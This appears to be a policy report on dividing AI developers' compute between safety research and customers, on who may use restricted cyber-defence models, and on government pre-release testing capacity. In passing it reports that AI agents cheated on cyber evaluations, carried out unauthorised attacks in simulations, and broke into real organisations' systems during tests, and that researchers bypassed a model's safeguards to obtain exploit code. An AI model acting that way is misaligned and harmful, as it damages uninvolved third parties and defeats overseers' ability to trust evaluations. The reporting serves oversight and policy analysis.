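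When capability research starts with more than about 64% of a developer's compute, the developer always loses less by taking compute for safety work from that research than from customers. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that the company should free compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%. The comparable figure for 2025 was 62%, just under the threshold. A regulator would need more detailed accounts before relying on it.

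### Early safety work

If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the assumed probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5% by the middle of the capability range, the probability falls to 51% for the same overall loss to customers. When the assumed probability starts at 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers these probabilities by less than one additional percentage point.

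Safety research is worth more early because its results reduce all the danger that remains, and three quarters of the assumed danger comes in the second half of the capability range. Customers also lose less when compute goes to safety early, because the developer has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

The AI Futures Project would concentrate a slowdown near the end of the takeoff, when the risk is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan finds that cuts to capability research usually work best at the start, because an early delay gives researchers more time before every later level of capability. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In Gan's baseline, its productivity stays the same. Safety's share of compute could rise relative to customers' only if safety research became more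 than about three times as productive over the takeoff. Nobody has measured how its productivity changes as models improve, although some safety problems may be impossible to study until more capable models exist.

### The assumed probabilities

The 75% and the 18 months come from an illustrative example in a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which stresses how uncertain they are. In the same example, strict limits on risk would reduce the probability to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect, and calculates the productivity of safety research from it. If the pause reduced the probability to 30% or 50% instead, the best customer-funded plan would end at 43% or 58%, respectively, rather than 51%.

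The baseline also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. In one variant, state risk continues from its level at the end of the takeoff and declines only as safety knowledge grows. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the probability of catastrophe in this variant is about 99%. The choice between customers and capability research depends much less on these assumptions, because they change the hazard from both sources in roughly the same proportion.

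### Telling safety work from capability work

A minimum safety share is useful only if somebody can identify safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with other goals, and developers know far more than regulators about what each project is for. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer at the baseline shares could relabel 10 percentage points of mixed work as safety research and report a safety share of 15% instead of 5%, without changing what its researchers do.

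The group proposes requiring developers to publish the work they do with this compute. A company that used it to improve its products would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check whether the company had published everything, which is easier than judging the purpose of each project. But a company would probably avoid using its best code in research it had to publish, which could make the results less relevant to its newest models. Some tests of restricted models would also be too dangerous to publish, and the plan for a national computing reserve has the same problem. The proposal allows exceptions for sensitive code and lets researchers ask auditors for others, but many projects would need exceptions in a crisis over a dangerous capability.

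Even honest safety research can advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would speed up capability progress as much as using another 5% for capability research. In Gan's formula, a developer that followed the 70%, 25% and 5% split would finish the takeoff about 15 months late without this effect and about 10 months late with it. Whether the proposal meets the 12-month deadline therefore depends on how much safety research advances capabilities, which is hard to observe.

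Gan also tests rules that a regulator fixes before knowing how safety research works. With the 11.5% service budget, the best fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice if safety work does not advance capabilities. If it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points. The capability gains shorten delays and so reduce the loss to customers, which would have let an informed regulator require more safety research. A government that mainly wanted to slow capability progress might instead lower the safety minimum.

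### Auditing the shares

Regulators could check the customers' share more easily than the safety share, because cloud providers can usually tell training from inference. A developer might still get around the rule by having an outside company generate training data with the developer's models and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would ban both such purchases and training on customers' data. It would also place auditors inside companies and give them almost the same access as employees, although it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were severe.

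Developers may not yet keep the records that auditors would need to check how compute is divided. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and plans it as a whole, not by individual workload, according to Gan. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no compute share for safety research, so the auditors have no figure to enforce. Checking shares would also take evaluators' time away from model testing unless accountants and automated tools did most of the checking.

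### Competing developers

Gan's calculation covers one developer that obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. The 12-month deadline stands in for competitors and is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The calculation does not show how a competitor would respond to a slowdown. Gan's companion papers cover competing developers and agreements between countries.

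*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models a race in which competing firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. The model has no separate pool of customers' compute for firms to draw on, so more safety means less speed.

Competition can discourage safety research. Suppose two developers each use 50 units of compute for capability research, and each one's chance of finishing first equals its share of their combined research. If one moves 10 units to safety, its chance falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, while both benefit from the lower risk. If both move 10 units, each keeps its 50% chance. A developer therefore gives up less under a minimum that binds every developer than by making a voluntary pledge alone. Competition may have contributed to the failure of OpenAI's pledge, though Kahn's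 sources also blamed internal politics. They said the team lost its only influential advocate when Ilya Sutskever left.

Competition also affects where the compute comes from. A developer that takes the 10 units from customers doesn't fall behind its competitors, as long as it can afford the lost revenue. If a regulator sets only a minimum for safety, developers will probably take much of the compute from customers, even where cutting capability research would reduce risk with less harm to customers.

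## Who may use restricted models for cyber defence

When a model is dangerous, its developer has to decide which customers may use it, as well as how much compute to give them. Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos, because a model that helps a bank find flaws in its software could also help a thief find them. Over the rest of 2026, Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed who could use the Mythos models.

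### The first 50 organisations

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

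The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread quickly, possibly to people who would misuse them, and meant Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

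Later that month, the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. The objections are known only from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Several of them described the security concerns, but only one mentioned the worry about compute. An unnamed official said only that the administration was balancing innovation and security.

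The security concern had some basis, since Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. The compute concern is harder to judge because neither side published figures on how much compute the model's users consumed. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had speculated that Anthropic limited the first release partly because it had less compute than its competitors.

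### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, over twice as many as in the April plan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with the US government and others, but does not explain why officials accepted a larger expansion than the one they had opposed.

The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access. This way of selecting users resembles allocating tests according to how much harm they avert, with Anthropic estimating the harm. It favours companies whose software many others use over organisations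 such as a small hospital with its own unusual system.

Anthropic did not list the countries. A person familiar with the expansion told the Financial Times that they included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The newspaper also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying tends to favour organisations that already have contacts at the company.

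Hours after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and could select those partners together with officials. The order also directed CISA to help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain these models where appropriate. Anthropic's 100-million-person estimate would tend to leave out defenders of this kind.

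Even federal agencies had trouble adopting Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks.

### The order against foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing members could use it. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After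 Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. This also shut out American defenders, whom the nationality rule was not meant to exclude. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members presumably kept the older Mythos Preview.

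Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain the specific security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

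Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, the order denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government published no evidence of its own. The test also covered only the bypass of Fable 5, not the concern about unauthorised access to Mythos.

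### From partial release to open applications

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic confirmed the approval but not how many organisations it covered. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that it included more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

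The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI itself said that officials had requested the limit and that it had given them the partners' details (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics had meanwhile written to the administration to express concern about its actions.

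According to Fortune (2026), the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's two models on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this publicly. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign Glasswing members still had to wait for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was coordinating their access with the government. The government therefore still had influence over who could use Mythos 5 after it lifted the formal controls.

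In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's cyber capabilities available through other companies' security products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, claims that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to US organisations in September. Anthropic described that version's users only as a small set of vetted organisations.

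Access widened much further on 6 October, when Anthropic began accepting applications for the Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program. By November it was also offering Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview had cost. The lower price suggests that each request now used less compute or that Anthropic had more compute to sell, either of which would weaken the compute objection from April.

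### Applications, criteria and refusals

| Programme | Who applies | Who decides | Known criteria | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October | Open-source maintainers could apply; other organisations approached Anthropic | Anthropic, with pressure from the US government | Importance of the software; security requirements | Anthropic described no appeal |
| Cyber Verification Program, since October | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Anthropic, working with the US government on the highest tier | Identity, security controls and proof of legitimate work | New application after seven days |
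| Daybreak | Security researchers and organisations | OpenAI | "Trusted defenders" doing authorised security work | OpenAI described no appeal |
| Trusted partners under the June order | Companies seeking early access | Developers and officials together; reportedly officials alone | Not public | The order creates no legal right to access |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. One, Defense Access, is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and individual researchers who analyse malicious software or respond to attacks. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Another, Red Team Access, is for organisations that attack computer systems, with the owners' permission, to find weaknesses. It allows up to 75 users. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but was missing that target because of high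 demand.

Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, with no target date for a decision. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. All three tiers include Mythos, with safeguards that vary by tier, so an individual with a paid account can now use a version of a model that only about 50 organisations could use in April.

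The October rules largely replaced Anthropic's judgement about whose software mattered most with requirements that any applicant can read. A refused applicant can correct a specific weakness and apply again, but nobody outside the original process reviews the decision. The requirements favour established companies. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

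From 15 December, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing and bars long-lived access keys. These rules address a real danger, since a thief with a stolen key could use the model as if they were an approved defender. But such controls are hardest to set up for small organisations, which often have the weakest defences. The backlog for Red Team Access shows that staff who can check applications have become scarce too. A review that takes more than two weeks may be too slow for an organisation that has just discovered an attack.

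OpenAI's Daybreak is less transparent. Axios reported that OpenAI vets researchers and organisations before giving them models with stronger cyber capabilities. In its account of governments' use of Daybreak, OpenAI gives examples of approved work, such as reviewing software and testing fixes, but does not explain how it chooses between applicants.

### Gold Eagle and the White House list

The government launched Gold Eagle in July to carry out part of the June executive order. White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them, and helps decide which to fix first. An organisation could report a flaw or receive a fix through Gold Eagle without access to a restricted model. The official description does not mention Gold Eagle approving the developers' partners.

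CNBC reported on 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's approval before adding partners to Glasswing or Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The network attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. Quartz (2026) quoted a White House official who denied that the administration approved releases: "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

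The evidence that Gold Eagle itself approves the lists is therefore weak, but the evidence that the government influences them is much stronger. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed approval to restore Mythos 5, and OpenAI acknowledged that it limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request. The executive order says its framework does not authorise mandatory licences, but the June ban relied on export controls, a separate power. A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's model. The Center for American Progress makes this argument about OpenAI, and cites an Axios report that the administration gave the company "the green light" for a broad release of GPT-5.6 in July.

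In early August, the large developers agreed to the voluntary framework the executive order had called for. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration planned to keep the framework private. The public does not know which models it covers or which companies are trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

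Officials have a reason to keep some of the framework secret. The order calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and publishing the exact tests could help foreign attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But this does not justify hiding how officials choose partners. A company that doesn't know the criteria cannot tell whether officials rejected it for weak security or for political reasons. Political rejection is a realistic possibility, since the administration was fighting Anthropic in court while it helped decide who could use the company's models.

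### Access for allies, Ukraine and India

Allied governments wanted Mythos from the start, but at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it. By early July, European governments were frustrated with US control over access. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Politico in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the dispute to stay off the official agenda of the NATO summit in Ankara.

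Several of these governments have since obtained OpenAI's models through Daybreak. NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI. ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have access. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure. Having two suppliers protects these users if one company withdraws its model, but both are subject to US export controls.

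NATO's consumption shows that the number of approved organisations is a poor guide to how much compute they need. At Mythos Preview's original prices, 300 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million if all were input and $37.5 million if all were output. Anthropic's $100 million in credits, divided equally among 50 organisations, would have given each $2 million, enough for at most eight days at NATO's rate. The comparison is rough, because NATO's figure concerns OpenAI's models and developers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. Still, officials worried about compute could have capped each organisation's monthly use, or given government requests priority, instead of opposing all 70 new members.

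An agency with access to a restricted model may still make little use of it. CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, recently obtained Mythos but is running only small, controlled experiments on limited data, a senior official told The Indian Express in November. The official said CERT-In did not want to expose sensitive information about government systems and critical infrastructure to a powerful model on servers the agency did not control.

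CERT-In's concern is reasonable, because a model that searches a power company's software for flaws has to read the software, and its answers describe how to attack the company. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor misuse, although some customers are exempt. The Indian Express also cited a June report in the Financial Times that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. The Indian official did not give this as a reason, but any foreign agency would probably consider it before uploading a list of its weaknesses. CERT-In had also recently revealed that AI agents, which The Indian Express traced to Anthropic and OpenAI, had gained unauthorised access to Indian companies' data.

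Anthropic is developing a system that would store prompts and answers on equipment the customer controls. It would address part of the concern, but the model would still process the data on outside servers. Agencies that refuse outside processing would need a copy of the model's weights to run it themselves.

### What the defenders found

According to Anthropic, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, an average of about 200 per organisation in less than two months. The model produces findings quickly, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic identified checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

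Suppose a company can fix 50 flaws a month and its older tools find 40. With a model that finds 200, it would fix 50 instead of 40, and its backlog would grow by 150 a month. The company could still benefit by fixing the 50 most dangerous flaws. If it also used the model to write patches and doubled its capacity to 100, it would fix another 50 flaws a month, compared with the 10 it gained from finding more.

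Organisations that cannot get a restricted model can still do some of this work with publicly available ones. Claude Security, a product that then used Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 model, helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. That total does not reflect how serious the flaws were, so it cannot be compared directly with Glasswing's.

A November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, gives better evidence on accuracy. Reviewers used advanced models, including OpenAI's through Daybreak, to examine 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them, about 84, as genuine. False alarms waste maintainers' time, so about four in 88 is a very good result. But the percentage covers only the findings that maintainers assessed and does not show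 how many flaws the models missed. The reviewers also combined several models, so OpenAI cannot take full credit for the result.

CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the large totals. None of these results includes a comparison with equally skilled teams working without the restricted models, so nobody knows how many of the flaws people would have found anyway.

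### Narrow or wide access

Each new user creates another opportunity for misuse or theft. If every organisation independently has a probability *p* of letting an attacker use its access during a year, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is about 5% for 50 organisations, 11% for 120 and 18% for 200. The April plan to go from 50 organisations to 120 would have added about 6 percentage points. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much damage the 70 extra organisations would have prevented. Members also differ, so it is better to weigh each applicant's own security against the importance of the systems it protects. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. Anthropic's investigation in April came within weeks of the first release, which suggests that the true probability could be higher.

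The harm from unauthorised access depends on how quickly the developer notices it. An intruder who uses a member's account sends requests through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and close the account. Someone who stole the weights could use the model indefinitely. Admitting more users through the servers mainly increases the risk of account misuse, so there is a much stronger case for tightly limiting who can hold the weights than for keeping the list of users short.

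Delaying access also gives defenders less time to prepare before attackers obtain comparable models. The Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. If attackers obtained a comparable model eight months after Glasswing began, a defender who waited until the October applications would have lost three-quarters of the head start. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Restricting access cannot prevent that, and organisations that have not patched their systems by then will be easier targets.

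Unpatched systems also endanger organisations that have fixed their own. A hospital with secure software may still have to close wards if an attack disables its water or power supplier. Narrow access can still protect many people if it goes first to the makers of widely used software, since one patch can secure millions of machines. It helps less with custom systems that only their owners can repair. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access.

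The security argument therefore supported limiting access to a small group in April, when safeguards were weak and the first members' software reached so many users. It weakened over the year as Anthropic added tiers, identity checks and monitoring, and as other developers caught up. A government that wants wide access for defenders could still reasonably restrict the most dangerous testing functions, which most defenders do not need.

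Predictable access also matters for keeping allies' trust. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the June ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the ban undermined the administration's effort to export American AI. Axios warned in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that foreign governments and companies might decide not to build on American AI.

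So far, the ban has not driven foreign agencies away from American models. NATO, ENISA and several European governments use them, and India accepted Mythos after the ban. But the loss of trust may affect how agencies use them. A government that fears another sudden suspension can use an American model only as an extra tool, so that its defences don't depend on it. A government that fears espionage can keep the model away from its most sensitive systems, as CERT-In has done. In either case, the approved user gets less protection than the size of the access list suggests.

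## Who tests a new model first, and how much testing can be done

Testers need a model earlier than the organisations that will use it, because the developer can still repair or withhold it before release. Since 2023, leading developers had voluntarily let AISI, the British safety institute, test many models before release. In autumn 2026 the US government asked two of these developers to put American testers first. It reversed the request within weeks, but testers and test environments remained scarce.

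### The dispute between Washington and London

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

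Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained why, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Anthropic said publicly that it was working with the US government to expand access in the United States and abroad, so it is unclear whether the company or the government decided to restrict access.

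Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request became public two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could presumably still have tested the public versions as an ordinary customer, but not versions with the safeguards switched off. It also kept publishing results on a model it had already tested, reporting on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

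On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. He said AISI was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

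Argon is weak evidence that the request had ended, because the reports of the request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence. Neither shows whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any arrangement was permanent.

Testing in the United States first is somewhat justified when a model can find flaws in American government systems, since officials may want to fix them before more people can look for them. But if American testers used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and AISI then needed three weeks, the two reviews would take 51 days, compared with 30 if both teams started together. An American-only review would depend on an institute with far less money than AISI.

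The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software for its users. Such findings give developers a reason to volunteer their models for testing, but probably not a strong enough one to defy the government that controls their exports.

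### Voluntary access and the EU's legal powers

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

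Under Article 92 of the act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to run the tests, if enough are available. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

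The law is less useful for testing before release because it generally does not cover research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to it. The Commission also has to consult a board of member states and give reasons for its request, which takes time. AISI has a weaker claim to access than the Commission but usually sees models earlier.

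A developer could face conflicting demands if the US government asked it to withhold a model it already sold in Europe. A voluntary American request would be a poor defence against a European fine. But an export-control order like the one in June 2026 would create a legal conflict, and the developer might withdraw the model from Europe in response.

### Five months of work and a $168 test

Late in 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network (a "cyber range") for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

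Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

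GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Many headlines cited a time of about five hours, but that was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

At the median costs, the 23 successful runs together cost roughly

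12 × $168 + 11 × $429 ≈ $6,700.

If one team spent all five months on the range, it used about 22 evaluator-weeks. At an assumed $20,000 a week, that would cost $440,000, about 65 times as much as the runs. The true ratio could be much lower, but more compute would still have done little to speed up the work. AISI needed specialists to build the network, and it needs them again now that the newest models solve it every time.

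The result has important limits as a measure of danger because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration error also made the range easier than AISI intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

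AISI can still use the current range to compare how quickly and cheaply new models solve it, and to find out when open-weight models catch up. In a previous study, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted or commercial models released four to seven months earlier. But once every leading model solves the range, AISI cannot use it to measure how much more the best ones could do.

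Testers cannot save much by shortening each run. AISI found that raising a model's compute limit changes the capability a test measures. If AISI had stopped GPT-6 Astra's runs after 24 hours, it would have missed at least half the successes, because the median successful run took 42.6 hours.

Evaluators also have to interpret the long records that runs produce. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a high score alone does not prove that a model has the skill being tested. AISI has released two tools that reduce this work. One, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and the other, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did. Both let evaluators run existing tests with fewer resources, but neither builds new ranges.

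### How a queue grows

A simple queue shows why a busy testing team can cause long delays. Suppose a team tests one model at a time. On average, λ models arrive each week and the team can complete μ evaluations a week. If models arrive at random and the length of each test also varies at random (strictly, if both follow an exponential distribution), the mean time from a model's arrival to the end of its test is

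1/(μ − λ) weeks.

The table uses a team that can complete one evaluation a week.

| Models arriving per week | Mean wait before the test (weeks) | Mean time until the test ends (weeks) | Share of time the team is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 5% |

If arrivals rise from 0.5 to 0.9 models a week, the team becomes less than twice as busy, but the mean time to results becomes five times as long. The team loses working time whenever it has no model to test, and it cannot recover that time when several models arrive together. An institute that wanted results within two weeks would have to leave its team idle half the time, which would be hard to defend in a budget.

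The formula overestimates delays if tests have a predictable length. If each test took exactly one week, the mean time at 0.9 arrivals a week would be 5.5 weeks instead of 10. But AI models may arrive closer together than the formula assumes, because competitors often release them at almost the same time. Three models came out on 22 September. A team that completed one evaluation a week would have needed three weeks to test them all, even if it had been idle beforehand.

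AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or roughly 0.3 a week. This rate of completed work doesn't measure capacity, since AISI has several teams and examines some models much more thoroughly than others. But it suggests that one thorough evaluation a week is a generous assumption.

The queue also shows how the American and British institutes could gain by dividing the work. Suppose each can complete one evaluation a week and developers release 1.8 models a week in total. If each institute takes half the models and keeps its own list, the mean time from release to completed evaluation is 10 weeks. If they share one list and whichever institute is free takes the next model, the mean falls to about 5.3 weeks. If both test every model, each institute's backlog grows by 0.8 models a week. A shared list works only if each government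 trusts the other's tests and can see the results.

### When tests themselves become dangerous

A crisis can reduce testing capacity just as more models need testing. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber capabilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. A week later it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

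Anthropic had a good reason to stop, because a test that attacks real companies causes the harm it is meant to prevent. But the halt affected cyber testing, which governments and customers needed most after the attack on Hugging Face.

AISI had an incident of its own while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued one of these attacks. By then, AISI had improved the security of its test environments, but it acknowledged that work remained. Engineers cannot build new ranges while they are securing a test environment.

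Investigations also use the same experts. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit organisation investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Automation therefore made up for part of the shortage of investigators but made the analysis less reliable.

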